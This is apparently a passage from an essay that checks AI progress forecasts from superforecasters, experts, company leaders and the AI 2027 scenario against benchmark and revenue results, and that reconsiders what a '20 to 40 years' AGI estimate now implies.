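| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
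| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

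Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario also did well. Events have moved at about 70–90% of its pace, though it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

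Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the kind of curve they follow, the effort that takes a model from 2% to 4% can later take it from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, but Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

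But forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks a separate survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 against the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. They were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, so forecasts depend heavily on who is asked.

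Some older forecasts also look fairly accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. It judged that, taking the milestones together, the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

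The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel was most wrong about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and much closer on how many work tasks people would do with AI. If everything arrived twice as fast as the experts expected, their 24-year wait for AGI would shrink to 12 years, moving the date from 2050 to 2038, which is also Ord's date. But the remaining progress may not resemble the part people have measured.

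The people who were disappointed in 2025 made the opposite mistake by expecting gains in mathematics to spread to messier work. So recent experience supports moving the panel's date earlier, but not by any precise amount. It supports an early date more strongly for an automated AI researcher than for a machine that can do every job a person can.

### Where 20 to 40 years now falls

Counting from Selman's 2018 interview, 20 to 40 years means 2038 to 2058. That range still contains both LEAP medians and both recent AI Impacts dates, and Ord's 2038 is its first year. Selman's later estimate of 2041 to 2046 also looks fairly typical of these forecasts. Hassabis, the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus forecasters all expect their milestones before 2038.

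Someone who says "20 to 40 years" in December 2026 means 2046 to 2066, later than the same answer meant in previous years. Of the estimates made since 2024, only the two LEAP medians fall in that range, and 2047 barely does. This once-common answer is now at the late end of the published dates. A person who gives it needs either a standard as strict as LEAP's or a reason to think progress will slow down.
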